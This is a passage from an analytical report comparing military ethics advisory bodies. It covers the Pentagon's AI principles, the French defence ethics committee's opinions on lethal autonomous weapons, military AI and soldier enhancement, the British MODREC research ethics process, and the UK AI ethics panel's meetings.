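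The first reading fits the following three years better. If the Pentagon had wanted only a good headline, which it had by the end of February 2020, it would not have needed to create a working group, order changes to military requirements or write the principles into the directive on autonomous weapons. Those steps took staff time and gave later officials something to enforce, although none of them shows that the Pentagon changed or delayed a particular system. The board influenced the terms Pentagon policy uses and the questions it covers, and through them one clause of a binding directive.

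In February 2020, Deasy and Shanahan promised that the Pentagon would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*. This was the one promise they made that could have stopped a programme. They also admitted that the department still had to define responsible AI.

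## Comparing texts: the French committee on autonomous weapons and AI

France had refused fully autonomous weapons two years before its defence ethics committee gave an opinion on them. Parly renounced their use on 5 April 2019, in her speech on the ministry's AI strategy. She asked the committee about such weapons on 10 January 2020, the day she inaugurated it. The Comité d'éthique de la défense replied with its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), dated 29 April 2021.

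With the refusal already settled, the committee could mainly influence how far it reached and what conditions applied to the weapons France still wanted.

### What France had already decided

The armed forces' joint centre for concepts and doctrine sorted robotic systems into four grades in concept work from 2018. A crew operates a remote-controlled system from a distance. A supervised system handles basic tasks such as navigation, while an operator decides on higher-level ones such as firing. A semi-autonomous system carries out a whole mission by itself, including designating targets and firing, but within a programme, area and period that humans set and it cannot change. A fully autonomous system can go beyond its original programme, and commanders have no link for controlling it or switching it off.

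French diplomats described a similar extreme in August 2019 at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In July 2020, while the committee was working, the deputies Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde published a parliamentary report with a much broader definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (SALA in French).

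To illustrate the difference, suppose a drone searches ten square kilometres for two hours and attacks any tank it recognises, without anyone approving each attack.

| Text | What makes a weapon fully autonomous | The tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Military concept work, 2018 | It can go beyond its initial programme and has no link to the chain of command | Semi-autonomous |
| French position at the UN, August 2019 | It can set or alter its own mission without human validation, and use lethal force without any human control or supervision | Not a SALA |
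| Parliamentary report, July 2020 | It can choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment | A SALA |
| Ethics committee, April 2021 | It can change its own operating rules beyond the set limits, and act without a commander's assessment of the situation | Not a SALA; acceptable on conditions |

The committee quoted the deputies' wording but adopted a definition much closer to the ministry's. It also noted that the military and diplomatic definitions describe an extreme, and that France was rejecting systems that did not yet exist. The timing of the refusal rules it out as evidence of the committee's influence. It is also weak evidence of restraint by anyone, because a state gives up very little by renouncing such weapons.

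### The line between SALA and SALIA

The committee's main contribution was a second category, the SALIA, or lethal weapon system with some autonomy. Commanders may give a SALIA tasks in "critical functions" such as identification, classification, interception and engagement. They must first assess the situation, take responsibility and limit the task in space and time. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or built-in features against malfunction, hijacking and commanders giving up their prerogatives to assess the situation and receive reports.

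A SALIA may therefore select and attack a target with no further human action, which is what most people outside the French ministry mean by an autonomous weapon. The drone in the example would become a SALA only if its software could, say, widen the search area after an hour without finding a tank and then attack there. In an annex, the committee acknowledged that the International Committee of the Red Cross calls some systems "autonomous" that the French military calls "semi-autonomous", and added that this affects how one classifies weapons already in service. To illustrate the accidents that could happen with a SALIA, the committee cited the American Phalanx, a ship's gun that, once switched on, detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention.

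The 2018 concept of a semi-autonomous system already included limits in space and time and a ban on self-modification. The requirement for safeguards went further. The committee reasoned that a weapon might occasionally bring a military advantage by exceeding its specification, and that a commander might then find this acceptable. In its view, the boundary between SALA and SALIA had to rest on technical or organisational guarantees, such as certification or a design that rules the behaviour out, rather than on proper use alone.

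This is probably the best idea in the opinion, since most promises of human control assume that the human wants to keep control. It is also the requirement most likely to create extra work, because an engineer has to build the safeguard and a tester has to try to defeat it.

### Four grounds for refusal

The committee called the soundness of the government's refusal "incontestable" and gave four grounds for it. One was that a SALA would break the chain of command, because it could carry out a mission nobody had ordered. Another was that it would violate the constitutional principle of "necessary free disposal of the armed force", under which the president and government must be able to direct the armed forces. The Constitutional Council had applied this principle in cases about soldiers' rights, and the committee extended it to machines.

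The third ground was that a SALA could not be guaranteed to comply with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. The committee gave the example of a soldier facing someone with an adult's build and a child's features who is pointing a weapon. Soldiers do not all respond to such a case in the same way, and the right answer depends on context and faint signals that a programmer could hardly list in advance. Finally, the committee argued that using a SALA would violate military ethics, which it summed up as honour, dignity, mastery of force and humanity. It expected this to cause a crisis of identity, and perhaps even of cohesion, in the armed forces.

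The grounds about command and the constitution follow almost automatically from the committee's definition of a SALA as a weapon able to leave the limits its commanders set. The legal ground applies more widely than the committee applied it. A SALIA patrolling an authorised area could meet the same armed child, and the area's fixed boundary would not help it decide. The ethical ground has a similar problem, since the committee's list of SALIA risks included soldiers feeling detached from the act of firing and trusting the machine blindly.

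The committee responded to this difficulty with conditions on SALIA instead of a ban, so the value of its position depends on those conditions and on whether anyone applies them.

### The conditions

The committee set out six principles and 25 recommendations. It grouped the safeguards under five headings that begin with C in French: command, risk control, legal compliance, knowledge and trust.

The rules for commanders are the most specific. Every SALIA mission needs an objective, limits in space and time, and rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change the objective or cancel the mission. Commanders must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation, and one SALIA must not give another a mission that exceeds the original limits. The committee was more permissive about machine learning during a mission. It wanted the ministry to define when this is allowed,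 although it noted that existing technical guidance favours retraining systems afterwards, so that engineers can check the new data.

For design, the committee wanted the ministry to analyse the risks of autonomy from the first statement of military need, including for equipment bought off the shelf. A commander could change a weapon's mission, but extending the conditions for which the weapon was qualified would require a technical and operational process. The committee also asked for mechanisms that guarantee human control, "including, if appropriate" emergency deactivation. It suggested a self-destruct device for machines that lose contact with command, and orders confirmed by two separate means. The words "if appropriate" make emergency deactivation optional, as the American board's phrase "human or automated" had done in a different way.

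The committee wanted training to start in basic military education and reach every level of command, and it wanted diplomats, engineers and politicians to understand the risks as well. It also asked for legal reviews adapted to autonomy and supplied 16 questions for officials preparing a new weapon. The questions include whether the system must be able to fire without human intervention, up to what point commanders can cancel its action, and what it should do if it loses contact or is uncertain about civilian harm.

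These questions could change a programme if officials had to answer them before signing a contract. But the committee set no deadlines and named no directorate to carry out its recommendations. In some of them, it endorsed work already under way, asking the ministry to continue its research and strategic monitoring, maintain its training and keep technical documentation up to date. The legal review procedure already required a weapon to be reviewed again when a change altered its functions.

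The committee clearly went beyond the government in one respect. Parly had renounced the use of SALA, and the committee said that France should not make or export them either. This restriction could become important, but SALA were defined so narrowly that it affected no existing French product. The committee also supported research on autonomy, partly so that French forces could defeat an enemy's SALA, and asked for ethical and legal checks to keep that research from leading to weapons beyond human control.

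### Traces after April 2021

The ministry's earliest visible response was to ask for more advice. The Comité d'éthique de la défense had left decision support systems out of its autonomy opinion because they are not weapons, and suggested that it might return to them. On 18 January 2021 Parly asked it about soldiers' digital environment, which the committee later presented as a continuation of its work on autonomy. Her request came three months before the date on the autonomy opinion, but she may already have seen a version. Two footnotes in the committee's later AI opinion date the autonomy opinion to 6 January 2021, and an annex to the published autonomy opinion refers to a progress report. If a January text survives, comparing it with the April one would show what changed.

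The clearest official credit came in parliament in July 2026, when Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, told the foreign affairs committee that the government had based its doctrine on SALA on the 2021 opinion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026). This cannot be right about the refusal, which came before the opinion, but it is more plausible for the permitted category. The diplomats' 2019 position had distinguished SALA from remotely operated weapons, automated weapons and decision-support software. It did not clearly provide for a weapon that makes its own engagement decisions within limits, and the defence ethics committee gave that weapon a name and an ethical justification.

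Officers and legislators now use the term SALIA, which the committee proposed, and this is fairly strong evidence that the committee influenced their ideas. *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, an article by officers of the Cercle Maréchal Foch published by Theatrum Belli, credits the committee with specifying the notion of SALIA and reports that France has chosen to develop these systems. A senators' report on drone warfare found that France already uses such systems under human control, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*.

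Later texts reproduce the committee's conditions less accurately. The officers' article gives, in quotation marks, a definition in which commanders delegate certain calculations within a "general framework", with no mention of time limits or technical safeguards. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, made the opposite error and added a safeguard that the committee never required. Citing the opinion, he wrote that France can accept a SALIA when the final decision to engage remains human, but the committee had listed engagement among the functions that commanders may assign to the machine.

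There is little sign of the recommendations in the documents that bind staff. When the committee reviewed French military AI policy in its later opinion, it mentioned no ministerial reply to the 25 recommendations and no doctrine, directive or armaments agency rule that carries them out. Pribetich cites none either in his account of the French position. Such rules may exist in classified or internal documents, so this is only moderate evidence that the ministry did not act on the recommendations.

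Legal review is a better test case because three successive texts address it. In 2021 the committee asked the ministry to define review procedures adapted to autonomy. Four years later its recommendation was that adapted procedures "must be applied" to AI. In 2025 France told the UN that the precise arrangements "will have to adapt" to machine learning and to changes after deployment. The future tense suggests that the work was unfinished. In both opinions, the committee also asked the ministry to formalise the chain of responsibility. The committee may simply have been repeating a good principle, but if the ministry had carried out the 2021 request, it could have said so.

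### France's position at the United Nations

The committee hoped its categories would help France persuade other states of its view, and it proposed an English abbreviation for SALIA. In July 2022, France, Germany and five other European states submitted a joint working paper in Geneva with a similar two-part structure. They proposed to outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate lethal weapons with some autonomy.

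The proposal resembles the committee's text, and its emphasis on the chain of command matches the committee's first ground, but each of its requirements could have come from elsewhere. The eleven guiding principles, which the Geneva experts had already affirmed and the committee reproduced in an annex, also called for a "responsible human chain of command and control". French diplomats had been separating fully autonomous systems from others since 2019. Other governments had been demanding prohibitions for years, and six co-sponsors had to agree to the wording. The committee may have helped French officials to present the half of the proposal on permitted systems.

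At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France promoted a declaration that repeated the formula about human control and the chain of command. By France's count, 28 countries supported it. France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239* describes the commitment as concerning the authorisation of a machine to make a life-and-death decision. This description does not mention the manufacture or export of such weapons, the point on which the committee had gone further than Parly.

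### The opinion on AI and defence

The document on AI more broadly, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), is undated. Pribetich told deputies that the committee delivered it on 14 January 2025. *Amendement n° AE1* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 12 February 2025, just after the Paris summit. The opinion probably dates from January and its publication from February. Pribetich also said that the opinion contains six principles, but it contains nine, so his testimony on details should be treated with some caution.

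Four of the nine principles are about law and national defence in general. France uses force only within international law, the whole nation contributes to its defence, a just cause does not excuse unlawful means, and military AI falls under the same law as other means of war. The other five defend responsible research, preserve doctors' freedom to decide, require systems to have defined uses and to have been tested for them, leave human decisions subject to the commander's reading of the situation, and require anyone who makes a decision to report it to a superior.

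The 12 recommendations cover the following:

- adapted legal reviews
- testing in proportion to the benefits and risks
- training and test data under the forces' control
- awareness of cybersecurity risks
- ergonomic studies in real and degraded conditions
- adjustable levels of automation
- training to notice when an AI function has failed
- keeping the skills to fight without AI
- formal chains of responsibility for command, control and execution
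- clear human responsibilities, including those of programmers and the people who label data
- feedback from operators
- long-term studies of AI's effects on organisations and relationships

None of these recommendations is directed at AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency. The agency had existed since May 2024, and its stated purpose was sovereign control of the technology, so it was the obvious office to receive technical advice. The opinion mentions it as background and as the source of six examples. One is software that draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres from an armoured vehicle. The committee could have asked AMIAD to publish error rates for this system in forest or fog, or to let outsiders test it. It recommended that the ministry test systems "at the right level", which leaves officials to choose the level.

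The committee's remit now included decision support, the largest gap in the 2021 opinion. The committee held that a commander must be free to reject the software's proposal and that colleagues should treat doubt as legitimate. It told commanders who are unsure to make the checks they need "when possible". The weakness of that phrase became clear in the July 2026 debate, when the deputy Aurélien Saintoul cited research on Israeli targeting software whose proposals officers sometimes approved in 20 seconds. The committee proposed no minimum review time and no limit on how many targets an officer may handle in an hour.

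The most disputed recommendation is that AI technologies should, where appropriate, let commanders and their delegates vary how far certain functions are automated. The committee had in mind situations such as a mass attack, in which people cannot react quickly enough. It also wanted decision tools robust enough to offer "reflex solutions" to a mentally overloaded leader.

Saintoul and colleagues saw this as a retreat from the French refusal of total autonomy, and credited Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations with noticing the change. They put quotation marks around a call for "flexibility" that does not appear in the opinion, although the recommendation comes close to it. Saintoul also wrongly told the foreign affairs committee that the earlier opinion had excluded autonomy, when it had allowed SALIA to engage targets.

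The shift was smaller than he described. In 2021 the committee wrote mainly about the limits commanders must set for machines. In 2025 it asked for systems that let commanders increase automation under pressure. It did not repeat the refusal of SALA, saying only that military AI covers far more than autonomous weapons and that readers should not confuse the two. Since it presented the new opinion as following the earlier one, the refusal presumably still stands, though the committee could easily have confirmed this.

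### What France copied

The 2025 submission to the UN is the best textual evidence that officials used the AI opinion. France repeated more than ten passages word for word or nearly so, among them the warnings about corrupted data, the call for ergonomic studies and the statement that human responsibility is a principle without exceptions. The changes are small but informative:

| Subject | Committee, January 2025 | France to the UN, 2025 |
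|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Necessary and sufficient" | "Appropriate" |
| Functions that commanders can adjust | Level of "automation" | Level of "autonomy" |
| Research | No prohibitions laid down in advance | No prohibitions in advance that are "too broad" |
| Thinking that accompanies research | "Ethical" | "Holistic", covering law, ethics and security |
| Data for retraining | Labelled by whether they conform to French values | Labelled |

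"Appropriate" is easier for other governments to accept than "necessary and sufficient", but it removes a standard that critics could have applied. The wording on research moved slightly towards restraint, because it allows for the possibility that some prohibitions are reasonable. Replacing "automation" with "autonomy" matters most. The committee had warned in 2021 that "autonomy" is an ambiguous word for machines, and had used it to describe computing decisions in changing conditions. A level of autonomy that commanders can raise sounds much more like the weapons that worry Saintoul than a level of automation does.

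The copying is a stronger textual trace of the opinion than anything in France's handling of the 25 earlier recommendations, but it does not prove that the committee originated the ideas. Serving officials sit on the committee, and both documents describe the same AMIAD projects in nearly the same language, which probably came from the agency. The borrowed passages gave diplomats ready-made wording to describe a responsible policy, but they did not require France to change a programme.

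France also used the committee for legitimation, independently of its advice. It told the UN that by creating the committee it had "demonstrated its intention" to make AI robust and safe, but the existence of an advisory body is not evidence that a system is robust.

### Restraint or permission

Some evidence suggests that the committee restrained French policy. It extended the refusal to use SALA to making and selling them, and it did not rely on commanders alone to respect that boundary. It gave reviewers questions that a badly designed weapon would fail. It also included an annex about lost radio links, which a minister seeking only public approval for the "Terminator" speech would not have needed.

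There is more evidence that it cleared the way for armed autonomy. The committee praised the performance, precision and endurance of SALIA at length and urged France to keep up with its rivals. It advised that future bans on SALA, in French or international law, should not extend to SALIA. In 2025 it warned that civilian rules, including the EU's AI Act, could hold back European research and military operations, although that law exempts military systems. Politicians have used the distinction for the same purpose. In July 2026 Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, speaking for the centre-right Horizons group, supported a treaty against full autonomy but insisted that partial autonomy brings "essential" operational advantages.

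The committee made the military's existing plans easier to explain and defend, and attached conditions that did not bind the ministry. It seems too strong to say that the committee gave the programmes permission, because the military had described semi-autonomous weapons in 2018 and nothing suggests that it was waiting for ethical clearance.

Those conditions matter more as the line between the categories becomes harder to enforce. Pribetich called the French criterion too formal and open to circumvention. A state could build weapons that stay just inside the limit in peacetime, then quickly raise their autonomy in a war, much as a country can stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. The adjustable automation that the committee recommended in 2025 would make such a change easier, unless engineers also built in the safeguards it had asked for in 2021.

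The ministry's Pendragon project may soon provide a suitable case. It aims to field a robotic combat unit by 2027, according to Theatrum Belli. One of the 2021 recommendations would stop a robot in such a unit from sending another robot beyond the limits a commander had set. If that rule appears in Pendragon's requirements and was missing from an earlier draft, the committee will have changed a weapons programme.

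## Opinions on enhanced soldiers, and committees that can refuse an experiment

On 10 January 2020, Parly asked the French Defence Ethics Committee for opinions on human enhancement and autonomous weapons. The opinion on enhancement came first. The members debated it that July, and the ministry released it on 4 December as the *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020).

Soldier enhancement is a useful comparison with military AI because two kinds of ethics body deal with it. One kind advises the minister, who decides whether to give soldiers a drug or an implant. The other, the research ethics committee, can stop scientists from testing that drug on volunteers by refusing approval.

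### The body barrier

The French committee considered only practices that cross "the body barrier". These include surgery, implants, prostheses, vaccines and drugs such as malaria tablets, slow-release caffeine and modafinil, a narcolepsy medicine that keeps healthy people awake. The committee excluded exoskeletons, virtual reality headsets and training. One member told Philosophie Magazine (2021) that exoskeletons raised no particular ethical problem then, but could do so if, for instance, they were linked to other enhancements.

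Defining enhancement by whether something enters the body is easy to apply, but it does not match the ethical risks very closely. A malaria tablet counts as an enhancement and a headset that selects what a soldier sees does not, although the headset may affect a decision to fire far more. The committee recognised this problem, writing that digital equipment could impair judgment and that it might return to the subject. About six weeks after publication, Parly asked it to do so, which makes the enhancement opinion more likely to have prompted her request than the one on autonomous weapons.

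An appendix lists 16 possible enhancements, including implants and surgery. The French forces already had seven of them, all vaccines or substances that soldiers swallow.

### Six prohibitions

The committee told the ministry to prohibit any enhancement that would:

- weaken the controlled use of force, cause a loss of humaneness or violate human dignity
- affect the free will a soldier must have when firing
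- lead a soldier to overstep military discipline
- involve eugenic or genetic practices
- endanger a soldier's place in society or return to civilian life
- have effects that nobody had researched beforehand

The ban on unresearched enhancements is the strictest. The committee allowed no exception for emergencies and rejected in advance the argument that soldiers have already accepted that they may die. The ban on genetic methods follows the French Civil Code, and the committee saw no reason to exempt soldiers from it.

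The rule on free will is harder to apply. The committee worried about substances that stop a soldier from feeling fear, compassion or doubt. An ordinary anti-stress drug may blunt such feelings slightly, and the committee did not say how much blunting was too much or who should measure it. None of the six prohibitions appears to have banned anything that French soldiers were using.

Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021), in *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, objected that the committee had taken a firm position, in favour of research, on a question debated for two decades. They considered it unjustifiable to modify a combatant's human characteristics. The committee had indeed written that research "must not be inhibited", because France might fall behind. It also wanted the armed forces' own research ethics committee, the *comité de protection des personnes*, to supervise that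 research. French law already required such a committee's approval for medical experiments on people, so the advisers' proposal did not change who could refuse an experiment.

### Consent, reversibility and risk

French law requires consent before a medical intervention. The committee kept consent as the principle but let the command override it in situations the ministry had formally defined. Soldiers already had to accept vaccination, but they could refuse drugs that alter alertness, which an instruction of May 2015 regulated. The committee thought that refusing caffeine did little harm, since 37% of the air force pilots in the 2011 Libya campaign took no such substances despite flying at night. Even when the command orders an enhancement without consent, the committee wanted it to tell soldiers the risks and record that it had done so.

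The committee also warned of "implicit coercion", in which colleagues or superiors make a soldier feel unable to decline. Yet it recommended that soldiers with the same qualifications and mission should generally receive the same enhancement unless they were medically unfit. That may keep a unit cohesive, but it also makes one soldier's refusal a problem for the whole unit, which is how such pressure arises.

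The committee asked the ministry always to aim for reversibility but did not make it a condition, conceding that nobody could guarantee it. The rule on civilian life is firmer and would exclude a permanent prosthetic arm with a built-in weapon. For each enhancement, the committee wanted the ministry to weigh the benefits against the risks, including the risk that an enemy hacks an implant, and to show what advantage the enhancement offered over an alternative. It also asked for written doctrine on each one's use and for medical supervision throughout.

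### The minister's reply

Parly responded at the innovation forum where the ministry released the opinion. According to the Ministère des Armées text of her speech, the French forces had no invasive enhancements beyond caffeine and vaccination, and such changes were not on their agenda. She said the ministry would always look for alternatives, such as putting a chip in a uniform instead of under the skin. She summed this up as accepting Iron Man's armour and rejecting Spider-Man's mutation.

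Parly was stricter than her advisers on two points. The committee had left commanders to choose between, for example, eye surgery and night-vision binoculars, while she committed the ministry to looking for the non-invasive option. She also said that enhancements would have to be reversible. She agreed with the committee that exceptions to consent needed a justification, and gave vaccination as an example. But her promises about implants were easy to make because nobody planned to buy any, and she did not announce a new rule or cancel a project.

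She added that the committee's work must not slow research. Her examples of current work were radar that detects people through walls and a vibrating belt that lets two soldiers, or a soldier and a dog, signal to each other in the dark. Neither crosses the body barrier, so the opinion did not apply to them.

IRSEM's *Brève stratégique* (2021) called the opinion a fundamental step in understanding enhancement and developing it in the forces. This is weak evidence of influence, because IRSEM is the ministry's strategic research institute and its director sat on the committee. Deputies also heard Pêcheur discuss the opinion five days after its release, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2020).

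A direct effect is most likely in military health rules, but the committee mostly endorsed the existing ones. It saw no need to depart from the organisation set out in the 2015 instruction, and it referred to a 2019 instruction for legal reviews. One member, Philippe Rouanet de Berchoux, was well placed to apply the rest of its advice. According to the Ministère des Armées, he became director of the military health service on 31 October 2020, a few weeks after the committee delivered its opinion. Without a ministerial announcement, he could have changed how doctors monitor soldiers who take alertness drugs. If he did, outsiders would find it hard to separate the committee's influence from his own judgment.

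### Overload and dependence on machines

The Comité d'éthique de la défense answered Parly's January 2021 request with its *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022), which covers military software and networks as well as soldiers' own phones. The committee accepted that digital tools take over some mental work, but described how they can weaken human control. People who rely on automation become worse at noticing its errors, and some stop wanting to take back control. Too much information can narrow people's attention and leave them with a poor understanding of what the system is doing. As reactions get faster, humans may gradually drop out of the process.

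Several of the 17 recommendations would give designers and testers specific tasks. The committee wanted them to assess psychological effects, such as detachment and reduced vigilance, from research through to use. It also asked the ministry to define a guaranteed standard for the human and the machine together. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly 97 times in 100, but after six hours the officers using it have stopped checking and approve the three errors too. Testing the program alone would not reveal that the officers had stopped checking. The committee also wanted exercises with biased information, too much information and failing networks, so that commanders could still decide without their usual screens.

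The committee also recommended that the command decide how much human error it would accept when a soldier's own assessment contradicts the machine's. Otherwise, officers may expect punishment if they overrule the software and turn out to be wrong, which makes following it safer for their careers. The committee noted that digital logs would encourage people to judge such decisions in hindsight, and responded that transparency "at any price" should not be a goal in itself. This position might protect soldiers from unfair blame, but it could also give a ministry a reason to discard records that investigators need.

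The military health service was already studying mental overload when the committee wrote its opinion, so the opinion did not start that research. In 2025 the committee repeated its call for work on degraded conditions, perhaps because the ministry had not acted, or perhaps because training has to be continual.

### British, German and American work on enhancement

In May 2021 the British defence ministry's think tank and the German armed forces' planning office published a study called *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*. It used a much broader definition than the French committee, covering any use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. The planners treated ethics mainly as something that would affect how far and how fast governments could go. They argued that defence could not wait for ethical views to change before engaging with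 the subject, and that ethicists and the public should have a voice but governments should decide. They also raised the possibility of a moral obligation to enhance people when this would protect them. The study set no policy and proposed no prohibitions like the French ones.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK took the opposite view in its study *Cyborg Dawn?*. According to the group's summary in *Military AI*, neurotechnology and genetic modification would encourage warfare unless governments regulated them strictly. The group thought enhancement now needed the kind of debate that autonomous weapons were already receiving.

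American research on neural devices has had both advisers and committees that can refuse an experiment. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme to connect healthy service members' brains to machines without surgery. The agency arranged for independent legal and ethical experts to comment on the work and its possible uses. They could not stop an experiment, but under federal rules the institutional review boards that approve research on people could.

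### How the British committee reviews an experiment

The UK Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC) also issues "opinions", but researchers cannot ignore them. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2024), a study that needs MODREC's review may not begin without a favourable one. The companion guidance, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2022), sets out the procedure:

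1. The lead scientist and the sponsor, which is the organisation legally responsible for the study, decide whether it needs review. It does if the ministry funds it or ministry staff are involved, if it seeks new knowledge that others can apply elsewhere, and if it gathers data from people.
2. The sponsor works through a checklist that includes insurance, finance and data protection. The sponsor's representative and the lead scientist must be different people.
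3. The applicants complete a form. The Ministry of Defence's *MODREC Application Form* (2026) asks how they will protect people who may find it hard to refuse, such as subordinates. They must also tell participants whether taking part, or declining, could affect their careers, and name an independent person who can hear complaints.
4. A scientific assessment committee checks the design, the safety of the study and its value to defence, normally within 20 working days. It also checks that the volunteers are not already in too many other studies.
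5. MODREC reviews the ethics and gives a favourable, unfavourable or provisional opinion. A provisional opinion asks for more information. The limit is 60 working days, or 20 for low-risk studies, and the clock stops while applicants answer questions.
6. After a favourable opinion, the sponsor may give permission to start. Researchers may not approach any participants before then.

Later changes to the study also need approval, and MODREC can withdraw its favourable opinion if new information emerges. Researchers must send MODREC a summary of their final report within a year of finishing, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Apply for ethical approval for MOD research involving humans*.

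MODREC normally has no more than 18 members, at least a third of whom should be lay people. The ministry must advertise vacancies and interview candidates, whereas outside experts join the AI ethics panel by invitation. Military advisers attend MODREC's meetings but cannot vote. The head of the Defence Medical Services appoints the committee's members and the ministry pays for its work, so it is not fully separate from the ministry. But it must give clear reasons for a refusal, and its rules forbid it to give in to political pressure or "strategic concerns".

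The ministry accepts the delay this causes. The ethics stage typically takes about two months, on top of the scientific review. Roberts warned in *DMS research and MODREC*, a guide for military medical researchers, that the process could be daunting. An urgent operational need speeds up the review but does not remove it.

It is unclear how often MODREC refuses a study. Its rules require an annual report listing the decision on every application, but figures for approvals, revisions and refusals do not seem to be readily available. Australia's equivalent, the Departments of Defence and Veterans' Affairs Human Research Ethics Committee (DDVA HREC), publishes annual reports online. It met eight times in 2019, according to the DDVA HREC's *Report to the Vice Chief of the Defence Force* (2023). For 2021, DDVA HREC (2023) reported four non-serious adverse events, two deviations and no complaints.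 Even a count of refusals would understate such a committee's influence, because a provisional opinion can make scientists drop a risky procedure, and those who expect a refusal may never apply.

### What the veto leaves out

MODREC's power ends with the experiment. If a trial shows that a drug keeps soldiers awake safely, the committee has no say in whether the army issues it or whether a commander may order people to take it. It also cannot police a study it has approved, though it can withdraw its support and alert the bodies responsible for enforcement.

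Equipment trials are mostly exempt from ethics review. Under the ministry's guidance, evaluators may record how quickly a person acquires a target, how accurately they aim and how heavy the mental workload feels without seeking review. A study needs review if one of its main purposes is to learn how the equipment affects the person.

Suppose 30 officers try out software that ranks targets. MODREC has no role if the army wants to know whether they can operate it, but the study probably needs its approval if psychologists want to know whether the software makes officers less likely to question a bad recommendation. The lead scientist and sponsor decide which description fits, even though the software and officers are the same in both cases. Research into overreliance on machines, which the French committee asked for in 2022, could therefore face stricter ethical scrutiny in Britain than the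 purchase of the machines.

### Why experiments got a veto and software did not

The ministry copied its system from medicine, modelling its rules on those of the UK health departments. Hospitals and universities had used research ethics committees for decades, and doctors who ignored them could lose their right to practise. MODREC also has official recognition to review medicine trials on armed forces personnel, according to the Health Research Authority's page *Non-NHS Research Ethics Committees*. When the ministry set up its AI panel in 2021, there was no comparable civilian system for software to copy, and no law required it to create a panel. But legal duty doesn't fully explain the difference, because MODREC also reviews interviews and questionnaires, which the law on medicine trials does not cover.

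Liability probably mattered too. In 1953 Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, died after scientists at Porton Down, the government's chemical weapons research site, put liquid nerve agent on his arm. A second inquest in 2004 returned a verdict of unlawful killing, and in 2008 the ministry agreed to pay £3 million to other veterans of the tests. The ministry's no-fault compensation scheme for research injuries covers only studies that MODREC has approved, which gives sponsors a financial reason to apply. If faulty targeting software killed a civilian abroad, the family would usually find it much harder to bring a claim.

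Researchers can also identify volunteers, inform them and ask for their consent. Engineers do not know whom their targeting software will endanger, so those people cannot consent. Consent forms are therefore of little use for weapons, but this does not explain why there is no veto, since lawyers can block a weapon without consulting the people it might hit. Soldiers who evaluate equipment are as identifiable as volunteers in a drug trial, yet their trials are mostly exempt.

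The limited consequences of refusal seem at least as important. When MODREC turns down a study, the ministry loses one experiment, which the scientists can often redesign. If a committee turned down a targeting system, an armed service might go without a capability its enemies already had. Invasive enhancement was also marginal enough for Parly to say that it was not on the agenda, whereas no defence minister would say that about AI.

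Research ethics committees also have a narrower job than the AI advisers. Under American federal rules, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A board can therefore reject a brain implant because the surgery is too dangerous for the volunteers, but not because it thinks soldiers should never control weapons by thought. Ministries have given committees that protect volunteers the power to refuse an experiment, but can overrule the advisers who consider which weapons and enhancements to field.

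## Minutes and testimony from the UK's AI ethics panel

Unlike the French committee, the British panel issued no formal opinions. Its members commented on the ministry's drafts in private, and outsiders know about their advice mainly because the ministry published minutes of all 11 meetings from March 2021 to December 2025. The minutes show, with gaps, what officials brought to the panel and what members objected to. Two later texts, the 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and the 2024 rules on dependable AI (JSP 936), show which objections the ministry may have acted on.

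### Eleven meetings

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2021) records Chris Moore-Bick, the official who led the policy work, telling the first meeting that the panel would meet frequently initially and then quarterly. Quarterly meetings would have totalled 20 by the end of 2025, but the ministry held 11, well short of its plan. This broke no rule, because the terms of reference treated one formal meeting a quarter as a maximum.

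| Date | Chair | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Permanent Secretary | Draft ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | Director general for security policy | Revised principles and example uses |
| 7 October 2021 | Second Permanent Secretary | Putting the principles into practice |
| 5 July 2022 | Second Permanent Secretary | Reactions to the published policy |
| 19 April 2023 | Another director general | Draft document on implementation |
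| 15 September 2023 | Second Permanent Secretary | Case studies of three AI projects |
| 25 January 2024 | Second Permanent Secretary | The Lords report; a drone to help battlefield medics |
| 24 May 2024 | Second Permanent Secretary | Carrying out JSP 936; urgent purchases |
| 26 September 2024 | Second Permanent Secretary | Training cards and a risk assessment toolkit |
| 19 February 2025 | Second Permanent Secretary | AI agents that pursue goals with some independence |
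| 3 December 2025 | Chief scientific adviser | Revising the policy; decision support systems |

After March 2021 the panel's meetings were at least three months apart, and three of the gaps lasted about nine months. The meetings with times recorded in the minutes took between 90 minutes and two hours, so the panel probably met for about 20 hours in total over nearly five years. Members could also send written comments between meetings, and did so on the principles.

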